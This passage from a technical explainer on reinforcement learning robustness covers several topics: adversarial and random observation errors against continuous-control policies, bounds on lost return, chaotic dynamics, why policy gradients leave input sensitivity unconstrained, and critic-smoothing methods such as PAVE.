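where the action is μ(ŝ) and s′ is the next true state. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the answer. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had already set up the attack in this way and trained attackers with DDPG. They also showed that, for a deterministic policy, the only thing about a false reading that matters to the attacker is which action it produces.

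On the cart, the worst adversary at k = 1.9 always makes the displacement look larger than it is, so the controller overshoots further. At k = 0.5, the worst adversary makes the displacement look smaller, and the controller stops correcting too early.

Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder. Zhang and colleagues prove two negative results with an example of three states and two actions. Action 2 earns a reward of 1 in state 1 and moves the system on to state 2, while action 1 earns 1 in states 2 and 3 and never leads back to state 1. The adversary can make any state look like any other, and γ is 0.99. These are the discounted returns under the worst adversary:

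| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for exact readings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With exact readings, the best policy earns 100 from every state. The adversary reduces this to 0 by showing it a state that calls for the other action, and can do the same to any deterministic policy that responds differently to different readings. The coin toss ignores the reading, so it still earns 50 from each of the three states under attack. No deterministic policy matches that from all three. An ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but this example shows that a process under attack may not.

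The example also has no optimal policy in the strict sense of one that does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, a policy must take action 1 on every reading, and then it earns nothing from state 1. If each starting state is equally likely, though, always taking action 1 earns 67 on average, more than the coin toss.

The adversary in this example is very powerful, as it can disguise a state as one that needs the opposite action. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, allow only false readings that do not change the optimal action. An optimal policy then always exists, and it is the same as with exact readings. This restriction fits continuous control poorly, although they consider it a good description of most practical tasks. If the pendulum rule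 −8θ − 2ω were optimal, an error would leave its action unchanged only if the velocity error were exactly −4 times the angle error, unless the torque was at its limit.

### Why the bound on lost value says little

Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss from any starting state:

loss ≤ 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max × D

At γ = 0.99, the bound is about 19,800 × R_max × D, where R_max is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions for a true state and an allowed false reading. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

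Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the constant is wrong because the 2020 proof omits a division by 1 − γ in one term. The corrected constant is 2R_max/(1 − γ)², or 20,000 × R_max, which is only 1% higher. Their version also replaces the largest distance with the average over the states the policy visits, which can be much smaller. Russo and Proutiere's 2019 bound reaches the same 20,000 in the worst case and is lower for policies whose values are small.

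On the pendulum, rewards lie between −16.3 and 0, so no attack can reduce the discounted return by more than 1,630. The corrected bound is 326,000 × D, which is below that maximum only if D is below 0.005. For a deterministic policy, D is 1 if any allowed error changes the action at all. The bound is then 200 times the largest possible loss.

To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the deterministic action. If an error shifts the action by a small distance d, the total variation distance is about 0.4d/σ (their formula gives twice this because it omits a factor of one half). With σ = 0.2 N m, a tenth of the pendulum's maximum torque, the bound is informative only for shifts below 0.0025 N m. Under the example rule, an observation error of 0.0003 produces a shift of that size. Yet a constant angle error of 0.02 rad, about 65 times larger,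 reduces the settled pendulum's discounted return by only about 0.3.

Andam and colleagues derive other bounds that also use the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. These bounds distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, but still contain a term of about 19,800 times the largest advantage. They are more useful as a reason to penalise changes in the action during training than as a guarantee for a particular robot. Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible to certify a return for most tasks, because the dynamics and rewards are too complex.

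### Attacks on unprotected policies

Researchers measure the loss by attacking trained policies in simulation. Zhang and colleagues attacked 11 DDPG agents trained without any protection. Under the strongest of five attacks, the median score fell from 1,487 to 142 on Ant, a four-legged robot, and from 3,302 to 606 on Hopper. The attack budgets on normalised readings were 0.2 for Ant and 0.075 for Hopper. Russo and Proutiere had expected DDPG to produce relatively smooth and resistant policies, and it did in their simpler tasks, but the results on legged robots show that this does not hold for every task.

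Performance depended heavily on the type of error. A PPO policy for the simulated humanoid scored 5,271 with exact readings, 5,648 with random errors and 884 under the strongest attack, which had the same maximum error as the random errors. The difference between the first two scores is within the spread between episodes.

Moving the action as far as possible did not always do much harm. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the maximal action difference attack reduced a PPO policy's score only from 4,620 to 4,469. The Robust Sarsa attack, which trains a new Q function for the finished policy and then searches for a reading that leads to an action with a low value in the true state, reduced it to 914. An older attack, also guided by a value function, reduced it only to 4,589. PPO learns only the value of states, so that attack searched for readings that looked like bad states, and the policy's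 response to such a reading can still be good in the true state.

Li and colleagues repeated these tests with stronger attackers, trained by reinforcement learning to reduce the policy's return. One of these, PA-AD, first chooses a direction in which to change the action, then finds a reading that pushes the action that way. The scores below are for the median of 17 training runs of unprotected PPO. The last column gives the lower of the two scores under two learned attackers.

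| Robot (ε) | Exact | Random | Largest action change | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,081 | 2,923 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 5,048 | 4,463 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,381 | 5,329 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −3,107 |

The Walker2d result from 2020 still holds, with an attack that seeks the largest action change lowering the score by only 3%. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the same attack lowers the score by 82%, slightly more than the Robust Sarsa attack does. The size of the action change therefore predicts the damage well on HalfCheetah but poorly on Walker2d. A likely reason is that the largest change on Walker2d points in a direction where Q is flat, although a gradient search that failed to find the largest change would produce the same result.

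Each stronger type of attack has lowered the scores, so −3,107 is only an upper limit on Ant's worst-case score. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 attackers with different settings against each policy, compared with 30 to 216 in earlier studies, which took about 1,382 processor-hours per policy. Some policies trained with protection against attacks still collapsed, including one on Walker2d whose score fell from 6,129 to 401.

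These attacks also assume an attacker who can falsify every reading at every step, and the learned attackers are trained against the finished policy beforehand. A uniform budget allows the same normalised error on a precise joint encoder as on a noisy velocity estimate. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) instead gives each reading its own limit, which can vary with the state. Such limits probably give a more realistic worst case for a robot that nobody is attacking.

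### Random noise

Ordinary sensor noise does much less damage. Ahn and colleagues tested unmodified PPO and SAC policies with independent uniform noise on every reading. A noise level of 0.1 means errors of up to 10% of each reading's standard deviation. These are average scores over ten training runs:

| Noise level | PPO, Hopper | SAC, Hopper | PPO, Walker2d | SAC, Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
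| 0 | 2,658 | 2,656 | 3,510 | 4,189 |
| 0.1 | 2,681 | 2,624 | 3,706 | 4,072 |
| 0.2 | 2,299 | 2,176 | 3,301 | 4,032 |
| 0.3 | 1,852 | 1,777 | 2,851 | 3,726 |
| 0.5 | 1,343 | 1,114 | 1,652 | 2,902 |

At a level of 0.1, the differences are well within the uncertainty of several hundred points either way. At 0.5, SAC keeps 69% of its score on Walker2d but only 42% on Hopper. In Li and colleagues' tests, by contrast, a learned attacker removed 93% of PPO's score on Walker2d with errors of at most 0.05 in normalised units. The two studies scale their errors differently, so the comparison is rough, but scaling alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

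Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on unmodified TD3 policies, with five training runs, in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*. On Walker2d, the score was 4,834 without noise and 4,688 at a noise level of 0.1. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the score fell from 228 to 189.

Noise degrades a policy's actions sooner than its return. On Walker2d, a noise level of 0.1 lowered TD3's return by 3% but raised its smoothness score (where higher means more oscillation) by 20%. Ahn and colleagues' SAC policy lost 4% of its return at a noise level of 0.2, while its smoothness score rose by 56%. The simulated robot's body filters out much of the jitter. On a real robot, the same jitter could wear out the motors long before it affected the task, and the return would not reflect this unless the reward included a penalty for it.

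### Small errors that grow

A single error can also have lasting effects. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly two almost identical runs of a simulated robot drift apart. This is usually measured by the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ. A small gap between the runs changes roughly as e^(λt), so it shrinks if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. A system is chaotic if λ is positive but the runs stay within a limited region.

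Young and Pugeault trained SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 three times on each of seven tasks, from moving a point mass to making a two-legged robot run. Dreamer V3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. For each trained policy, they took 20 starting states, shifted the true state by 0.0001 in each dimension, and tracked the gaps between the shifted and unshifted trajectories for 1,000 steps. They rescaled the gaps every ten steps to keep them small. They also measured the same systems with no control.

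Without control, λ was zero in every task. SAC and TD3 made it negative in the three simple tasks (the point mass and two versions of balancing a pole on a cart). Dreamer V3 produced slight chaos even in those tasks. In the four walking and running tasks, all three algorithms produced chaos. In one example, shifting a walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees led to a clearly different run after about 50 steps.

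Young and Pugeault changed the true state once, whereas a sensor error changes only the reading. But a wrong reading at one step leads to a wrong action, which shifts the true state at the next. From then on, the gap behaves as it does in their experiment.

Dreamer V3 had an exponent λ of 0.161 when making the robot walk, so a small gap grew tenfold about every 14 steps. Discounting by γ^t offsets this growth only if λ is below −ln γ, which is 0.010 at γ = 0.99. Above that threshold, the constant L_Q from earlier becomes too large to be useful, and a small Lipschitz constant for the policy no longer guarantees a small loss. Young and Pugeault cite a proof by Wang, Herbert and Gao that, above the same threshold, the return can become a fractal function of the policy's weights.

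A policy can produce chaotic motion and still score well. The same Dreamer V3 policy averaged 949 out of 1,000, since two robots can fall out of step and both keep walking. But the rewards were also chaotic in these four tasks, and for one SAC walker, slightly different starting states led to very different totals, so a policy with a good average can still have some poor runs.

A negative exponent does not guarantee small effects either. On the cart at k = 1.9, λ is ln 0.9, or about −0.11, so any single error dies away, but an error that alternates in sign still produces a swing 19 times its own size. The exponent also describes the whole loop, A + BJ, rather than the policy's Jacobian alone, so part of the chaos may come from the robot's own dynamics, such as its feet hitting the ground.

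Young and Pugeault then added a penalty to Dreamer V3 for how far its predicted futures spread apart. The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks, for example from 0.169 to 0.065 when the robot only had to stand, but it became negative only for the point mass. With Gaussian noise on every reading, the penalised version scored higher in four of six tasks and about the same in the other two. Standing was one of those two, even though its exponent fell the most among the walking and running tasks.

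## Why does standard reinforcement learning leave the input gradient unconstrained?

The return depends on a policy only through the actions it takes in the states it reaches, so two policies that take the same actions in those states earn the same return, even if one has an input gradient a hundred times larger.

### The gradient that training follows

DDPG, TD3 and related algorithms adjust the actor's weights θ along the deterministic policy gradient, which *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives as

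E[∇θμ(s) ∇aQ(s, a)], evaluated at a = μ(s)

The average is over the states the policy visits. In each state, ∇aQ gives the direction in which changing the action would raise the return, and ∇θμ(s) describes how each weight changes the action. Their product is the effect of each weight on the return.

The algorithm draws a batch of stored states s₁, …, sₙ and changes the weights to raise the average of Q(sᵢ, μ(sᵢ)). *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives this objective for DDPG. The average contains the action at each sampled state, but not the action at a nearby state sᵢ + δ or the Jacobian ∇sμ. If ∇aQ is zero at every sampled state, the gradient with respect to the weights is also zero and the weights stop changing, however sensitive the policy is to its input.

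Other versions of the policy gradient formula also leave the input gradient unconstrained. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (2021) proves that when the training states come from a different policy, the states get different weights in the average, but the product being averaged stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that if a stochastic policy adds noise to a mean action, its usual policy gradient becomes the deterministic one as the noise shrinks to zero. With larger noise, training makes the better actions more likely at each sampled state, but it still doesn't compare neighbouring observations.

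The return limits some slopes indirectly. For example, training pushes the pendulum's angle gain above the 5 N m per radian needed to keep the rod upright. This happens because the pendulum passes through many angles, and good actions at those angles determine the average slope between them. The return has no such effect in off-data directions and very little in small gaps between visited states.

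### Two sensors that always agree

Suppose a controller has two sensors for the same quantity x. Both are exact during training, so every observation has the form (x, x). Suppose also that the best action is x, and consider the policy

μ(x₁, x₂) = k·x₁ − (k − 1)·x₂

On any training observation, the policy outputs kx − (k − 1)x = x, whatever k is. Policies with different k therefore take the same actions, pass through the same states and earn the same return. But their Jacobian is (k, −(k − 1)), so if the first sensor reads ε too high and the second ε too low, the action changes by (2k − 1)ε.

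| k | Jacobian | Action change for error (0.01, 0.01) | Action change for error (0.01, −0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | (5, −4) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 50 | (50, −49) | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At k = 50, errors of 0.01 change the action about as much as a real change of 1 in x. Since k can be any number, a policy can earn a perfect return however large its Jacobian is. This holds for any reward and any system in which the sensors agree throughout training. An equal error in both sensors has the same effect for every k, because it looks exactly like a real change in x.

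The two readings agree exactly in a simulator that computes both from one stored position. If they differ slightly in training, a large k makes the action jitter, which lowers the return. This effect can be weak. If x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.001, the jitter at k = 50 is about 0.05, and near the best action the lost return grows only with the square of the jitter. Deliberately adding observation noise during training strengthens the effect.

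### What gradient descent does in the off-data direction

The choice of k depends on how training starts. Take a linear policy μ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The derivative of the action with respect to each weight is the matching sensor reading, and both readings equal x. Each gradient step therefore changes both weights by the same amount:

Δw₁ = Δw₂ = learning rate × ∇aQ × x, averaged over the batch

Training can bring the sum w₁ + w₂ to 1, as the task requires, but it never changes the difference w₁ − w₂. If the weights start at (0.9, −0.6), they end at (1.25, −0.25). An input error of (ε, −ε) changes the action by 1.5ε both before and after training.

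To end at k = 50, the weights would have to start 99 apart, which ordinary initialisation would not produce. If both start at zero, they end at 0.5 each, and the policy averages the sensors. So the objective allows any k, but gradient descent in this small model usually ends with a modest one.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proves the same result for linear classifiers with many inputs. Each training gradient is a combination of training inputs, so the weights keep their initial values in every direction that the data do not use. The input errors needed to change the classifier's answer through these leftover weights shrink as the number of unused dimensions grows. In the paper's example, such errors can change the answer on more than 95% of inputs.

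Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend the argument to neural networks. They train the first layer of a two-layer classifier and keep the output weights fixed. With standard initialisation, the slope in the unused directions is very likely to be at least

√(½ × fraction of neurons active × fraction of dimensions unused)

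With half the neurons active and half of 376 dimensions unused, this is about 0.35, and the bound holds with a probability above 99.99%.

In an actor, as in a classifier, the gradient for a first-layer neuron is always a multiple of the input. Plain gradient steps therefore leave the actor's first-layer weights unchanged in the unused input directions. The later layers do change, and if their weights grow, they amplify the remaining slope in those directions.

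The popular Adam optimiser complicates this because it rescales the step for each weight separately. With two identical sensors, both weights receive the same gradients, so their difference stays constant. If the second sensor uses units half as large, the observations become (x, 2x), and the off-data sensitivity depends on 2w₁ − w₂. Adam adds roughly equal amounts to both weights, which changes 2w₁ − w₂. This can make the policy more or less sensitive, because Adam's rescaling does not depend on the sensitivity.

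Smaller initial weights reduce the leftover slope. Melamed and colleagues also tested a three-layer network on data that used only 28 of 784 dimensions. When the first layer's initial weights were smaller, an attacker had to add larger errors in the unused directions, but attacks within the data's own directions were almost unaffected. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, has a similar effect. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, the leftover weights would shrink to about 5% of their initial size after a million steps.

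### A narrow spike

A policy can also be steep in a direction that the data do use, if the steep part lies where the system rarely goes. Take a good policy μ with a one-dimensional state and add a triangular spike of height h and half-width w around a point c:

μ′(s) = μ(s) + h × max(0, 1 − |s − c|/w)

The spike has a slope of h/w. The sum that gave the loss from observation errors also gives the spike's cost, and *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* writes it as an average:

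return(μ′) − return(μ) = E[A(s, μ′(s))] / (1 − γ)

The average is over the states that μ′ visits, with later states discounted, and A is the advantage of the new action under the old policy. The two policies agree outside the spike, so A is zero there. If the spike's action lowers Q by at most C, the loss is at most C/(1 − γ) times the share of visits that fall inside the spike. That share is about 2wp, where p is the density of visits near c.

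For h = 1, C = 1, p = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this gives:

| Half-width w | Slope | Largest loss of return | Expected visits among a million states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 20 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 0.00002 | 0.2 |

As a spike narrows, its slope grows without limit while the loss shrinks to zero, so for any Lipschitz constant there is a steeper policy whose return is as close to the original as desired. The narrowest spike in the table would probably contain none of a million stored states, so training would have no data with which to remove it. The loss shrinks even faster with more dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the width of a spike reduces its volume by a factor of 1,024.

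The argument holds only if the density of visits stays bounded after the spike is added. A spike that traps the system, or one at a pendulum's balance point, can substantially reduce the return however narrow it is.

An attacker with a budget of ε = 0.05 can move a reading into the spike from any true state within 0.05 of c. The system spends about 0.1% of its time in that range, however narrow the spike is. With such an attacker, the possible loss is about 0.1 and no longer shrinks to zero with w. Small random errors would rarely move a reading into the spike.

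### What the usual ingredients smooth

Practical algorithms add several things to the basic gradient, some of which do smooth part of the problem.

**Exploration noise.** DDPG and TD3 add random noise to their actions during training. *Leveraging Randomized Smoothing for Optimal Control of Nonsmooth Dynamical Systems* (Le Lidec, Schramm and colleagues, 2022) connects such noise with randomised smoothing, which replaces a function by its average over random shifts of its input. In its example, a robot has to lift a cube. A slight upward force leaves the cube on the floor, so the cost does not change and its gradient is zero. If the force varies randomly, it is sometimes strong enough to lift the cube, so the averaged cost has a useful gradient.

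Adding noise to the action smooths the effect of an action on the outcome but leaves the policy's dependence on the observation unchanged. Le Lidec and colleagues shift only the control input, not the state, so that the system explores only states it can reach. In the two-sensor example, a noisy action moves the true x and both sensor readings change with it, so they still agree. Exploration can help against spikes because the system visits more of the state space.

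When TD3 calculates the training targets for its critics, it adds small, clipped random noise to the next action but leaves the observation unchanged. The targets then reflect the values of several nearby actions, which makes it harder for the critics to learn a sharp peak at a single action.

SAC adds an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping its actions random. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the entropy is ½ log(2πeσ²), which does not depend on the mean. All the two-sensor policies therefore receive the same bonus if they have the same σ. SAC usually passes its actions through a tanh, which makes the entropy depend on the mean, but only at the current observation. Lee and colleagues point out that the SAC actor still follows ∇aQ. Entropy bonuses and target noise can both affect the policy's slope indirectly by changing the shape of the critic.

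**Trust regions and clipping.** TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a predecessor of PPO, limits how far each update can move the policy. The limit is

E[KL(π_old(·|s) ‖ π_new(·|s))] ≤ δ

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Both distributions belong to the same state s. For two Gaussians with the same σ and means a distance d apart, the divergence is d²/(2σ²). A jump from k = 1 to k = 50 in a single update leaves every mean on the training data unchanged, so the divergence is zero and the update satisfies the limit. PPO instead clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each sampled action. In this example the ratio is exactly 1.

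Small updates can also add up. With δ = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, the typical action can move by about 0.028 per update, so a hundred updates in the same direction could move it by 2.8.

*Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* comes closer to controlling the Jacobian. Its update rule penalizes the squared difference between the new policy's Jacobian and the old one's. This penalty would be large for the jump from k = 1 to k = 50, but equally large for the jump back, so it preserves the existing sensitivity, whether high or low.

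A neural network uses the same weights for every observation, so an update at one state usually changes the actions at nearby states too. This makes isolated spikes less likely, but it does not limit the size of the weights. The linear two-sensor policy uses the same two weights for every observation, and its slope can still be arbitrarily large.

### Why many trained policies are smooth anyway

Few trained controllers look like the policy with k = 50. Gradient descent tends to reach some solutions rather than others with the same training score, which is called implicit bias. In the linear two-sensor model, gradient descent starting from zero reaches the solution with the smallest weights and the smallest Jacobian.

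Narrow spikes are unlikely for a similar reason. A ReLU network can build a spike of height 1 and half-width 0.001 from three neurons, but their input and output weights would need to be about 30 to 45. Standard initial weights in a layer with 256 inputs are about 0.06. A wide network could build the same spike from many neurons with smaller weights, but these neurons would have to line up precisely, and maximizing the return does not push training toward that arrangement.

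Networks also tend to learn slow variations before fast ones. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, trained four-layer networks on 1,024 points from the function sin(1/x), which oscillates faster as x approaches zero. The networks failed to reproduce the fast oscillations, and those trained by ordinary regression averaged them out.

However, implicit bias does not always favour the smallest slopes. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) studies controllers of the form u = Kx for linear systems, where the matrix K is the Jacobian and training starts from K = 0 with a limited set of starting states. The paper proves that the controller's output remains zero for any state at right angles to all the states encountered in training. But the system's motion can take it from the starting states into new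 directions, and training then changes the gains in those directions too.

In one of their examples, the uncontrolled system moves from one axis to the next at each step. With five axes, a horizon of 20 steps and a single starting state on the first axis, their formulas give a trained controller with gains of 1, 0.92, 0.84, 0.76 and 0.68 along the five axes. Policy gradient finds this steeper controller even though one with a gain of 1 on the first axis and 0 on the others would have the same, optimal training cost. The extra gain is useful here because it lets the controller handle starting states absent from training.

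The bias can also be harmful. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, notes that gradient methods often learn networks that small input errors can fool, even when more robust networks exist, and that the reason is unclear. Shen and colleagues write that current reinforcement learning algorithms often produce non-smooth policies. They attribute this to the complexity of deep networks and to the dependence between successive training samples, which makes many usual stabilising techniques less effective.

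The constructions are therefore compatible with the experience with trained networks. A standard algorithm may well produce a policy with a small input gradient, but a high return is no evidence that it has. The gradient has to be measured for each trained policy, including in directions the training data do not cover.

### TD3 and SAC without extra smoothing

Lee and colleagues trained unmodified TD3 and SAC five times on each of six tasks. The table gives average smoothness scores (lower is smoother), with standard deviations in brackets, and average returns.

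| Task | TD3 score | SAC score | TD3 return | SAC return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1.809 (1.311) | 0.434 (0.187) | 227.8 | 160.3 |
| Pendulum | 1.590 (0.571) | 0.548 (0.173) | −168.7 | −163.1 |
| Reacher | 0.053 (0.014) | 0.053 (0.016) | −3.55 | −3.73 |
| Ant | 2.039 (0.400) | 1.941 (0.289) | 4,299 | 5,276 |
| Hopper | 2.715 (0.483) | 0.773 (0.069) | 3,056 | 3,481 |
| Walker2d | 1.990 (0.208) | 0.748 (0.063) | 4,834 | 4,907 |

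On Walker2d, TD3 and SAC earned nearly the same return, but TD3's score was 2.7 times as high as SAC's. On Hopper, it was 3.5 times as high. This agrees with the theory, since policies with similar returns can behave very differently from one moment to the next. In the 2020 pendulum experiments by Mysore and colleagues, TD3 also oscillated much more than SAC.

But SAC's advantage is inconsistent. The two algorithms tied on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, and on Ant the gap was well within the spread between runs. If the entropy bonus directly limited the policy's slope, SAC's advantage would probably be more consistent. TD3's scores on LunarLander also varied widely between runs, so the random seed may matter a good deal.

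The experiment does not show what caused the difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that deterministic policies tend to overfit to sharp irregularities in the critic. SAC updates its actor with randomly sampled actions, which averages out some of those irregularities. But SAC and TD3 differ in other ways, and the policies may have learned different movements, such as a faster gait, which also affect the score. All the networks also used SiLU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, so the scores might differ for ReLU networks.

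### Policies that learn by imitation

Many robots learn from recorded demonstrations instead of rewards. In the simplest version, the training loss is

E‖π(o) − a‖²

where o is a recorded observation and a is the demonstrator's action. This loss also depends only on the policy's outputs at the recorded observations. In the two-sensor example, every k would fit perfect demonstrations equally well.

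Pan and colleagues compared such regression policies with flow policies, which start from random noise and turn it into an action over several steps. They estimated how sensitive each policy was in the 100 recorded states where the demonstrators' actions were most ambiguous. From each state, they added random noise to the demonstrator's action 64 times, ran the simulator for one step and recorded how much the policy's next action changed. They divided this change by the size of the noise, took the largest of the 64 ratios, and averaged over the states. These are the averages over three network architectures:

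| Task | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, state readings | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Push-T, camera images | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Kitchen, state readings | 14.07 | 12.43 |
| Tool-Hang, state readings | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| Tool-Hang, camera images | 1.65 | 1.37 |

In Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. In Kitchen, it completes four household tasks in any order. Tool-Hang requires very precise positioning. With state readings, the regression estimate was higher than the flow estimate for all three architectures in all three tasks, but the gaps in Kitchen and Tool-Hang were small compared with the reported spread.

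The difference between tasks was much larger, with the same kind of regression training producing an estimate about 16 times as high in Kitchen as in Push-T. Pan and colleagues argue that demonstrations are so sparse that two conflicting actions rarely occur at nearly the same observation. A policy can then fit both actions by switching sharply from one to the other somewhere between their observations, and they conclude that regression and flow policies both do this in complex tasks. Kitchen may be an extreme case because its demonstrators did the tasks in different orders.

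The estimates are not strict Lipschitz constants, because they are divided by the size of the noise in the previous action rather than by the change in the observation. Part of the gap between Kitchen and Push-T could therefore come from differences in how far one action moves the observation. The method also tests only states that the robot can physically reach. It would give the same result for every k in the two-sensor example, so it cannot rule out steep slopes in off-data directions.

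Pan and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of flow policies. If the actions for each observation cluster around a single peak, the policy's constant is at most √(1 + 1/κ) times that of the flow field, the function that the network learns to approximate. The number κ is larger when the actions cluster more tightly, and the factor is 1.41 when κ = 1. However, the training loss does not limit the flow field's constant, so the policy can still be steep.

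A low error on held-out demonstrations does not determine how the policy behaves away from them either. On Tool-Hang with one transformer architecture, a regression policy had a validation error of 0.084 and succeeded in 18% of attempts, while a flow policy had a slightly higher error of 0.089 and succeeded in 68%.

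## How does the learned value function make a policy steep?

DDPG, TD3 and SAC train the actor using ∇aQ, the critic's gradient with respect to the action, which depends on the observation. If a small change in the observation causes a large change in the action with the highest Q-value, an actor that closely matches that action will be steep.

### The slope of the greedy action

The greedy action a*(s) is the action with the highest Q(s, a). At a peak inside the action limits, Q has no slope in the action:

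Q_a(s, a*(s)) = 0

The same is true at every nearby s, so the left-hand side stays at zero as s changes, and its derivative with respect to s is zero too. By the chain rule,

Q_sa + Q_aa J = 0, which gives J = −(Q_aa)⁻¹ Q_sa

Here J is the Jacobian of the greedy action, and Q_aa contains the second derivatives of Q in the action. Q_sa is the mixed derivative, the rate at which the action gradient changes with the observation.

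Lee and colleagues derive a bound from this formula. Let M be an upper limit on the largest singular value of Q_sa. Let μ be the least curvature (a number here, unrelated to the policy μ), so that Q curves downwards by at least μ in every action direction. Then

‖J‖ ≤ M/μ

If both limits hold throughout a convex region, the greedy policy's Lipschitz constant there is at most M/μ.

A critic with one state variable and one action makes this concrete:

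Q(s, a) = −(c/2)a² + b·s·a

The curvature is c and the mixed derivative is b. The slope in the action is −ca + bs, which is zero at a* = (b/c)s, so the greedy policy has a slope of b/c. An observation error ε shifts the action by bε/c. Since Q falls by (c/2)(Δa)² at a distance Δa from its peak, the error costs b²ε²/(2c). With b = 1 and ε = 0.1:

| Curvature c | Slope b/c | Change in action | Loss in Q |
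|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2 | 0.1 |

When the peak is 20 times flatter, an action error of a given size causes one-twentieth of the loss. But the action error is also 20 times larger, and the loss grows with the square of the error, so the loss still rises by a factor of 20.

Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies both b and c by ten and leaves the slope unchanged. M alone therefore gives no information about how steep the greedy policy is.

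### Where the formula applies

The derivation requires Q to be twice continuously differentiable and its peak to be strict, locally unique and inside the action limits. When the greedy action is at a limit, a small change in the observation usually leaves it there, so the policy's slope is zero. With c = 0.05 and actions limited to ±1, this happens whenever s is more than 0.05 from zero.

If Q is completely flat in some direction, Q_aa has no inverse and there is no single best action. If Q has two distant peaks of almost equal height, a small change in state can make the greedy action jump from one to the other, even though the formula gives a modest slope at each.

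The formula also doesn't work for a ReLU critic, because the critic's second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Lee and colleagues use SiLU critics for this reason.

### A critic learns values, not slopes

Training fits the critic's output to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, but the actor uses only the critic's action gradient. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (D'Oro and Jaśkowski, 2020) points out that the critic learns this gradient only implicitly.

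A small error in the learned value can come with a large error in the slope of the greedy policy. Adding 0.01·a·sin(100s) to the quadratic critic with b = c = 1 changes no value by more than 0.01 for actions between −1 and 1. But the mixed derivative and the slope of the greedy policy now both vary between 0 and 2. With c = 0.05, the slope varies between 0 and 40, and the added term changes the greedy action by up to 0.2.

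It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Saglam and Kalogerias (2024) say in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* that accurate action gradients are hard to obtain from a learned critic. *Quasi-Newton Compatible Actor-Critic for Deterministic Policies* (2025) also states that a good fit to the values does not ensure accurate gradients or curvature, but that the mismatch is often negligible for smooth critics. D'Oro and Jaśkowski used a learned model of the system to train a critic directly on the gradients. Their agents learned at least as fast as the alternatives on every task in their main comparison, which suggests that ordinary critics' gradients could be improved.

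Lee and colleagues also tracked the mixed derivative during training. In TD3 critics for LunarLander, its largest value along test runs rose from 273 after 100,000 steps to 1,105 after 500,000. Some of this growth may reflect larger values of Q as the policy improved, and that part would not make the greedy policy steeper.

### PAVE: smoothing the critic instead of the actor

Lee and colleagues' method, PAVE (Policy-Aware Value-field Equalization), adds three terms to the critic's loss and leaves the actor's update unchanged. In the table, ξ is random noise with standard deviation 0.01, s′ is the next state, and v is a random vector whose entries are each 1 or −1.

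| Term | Penalty | What it approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-partial regularisation (MPR) | ‖∇aQ(s + ξ, a) − ∇aQ(s, a)‖² | 0.01² times the sum of the squared entries of Q_sa |
| Vector field consistency (VFC) | ‖∇aQ(s′, a) − ∇aQ(s, a)‖² | ‖Q_sa(s′ − s)‖², the change along the system's own motion |
| Curvature preservation (Curv) | max(0, vᵀQ_aa v + 1) | how far the total downward curvature falls short of 1 |

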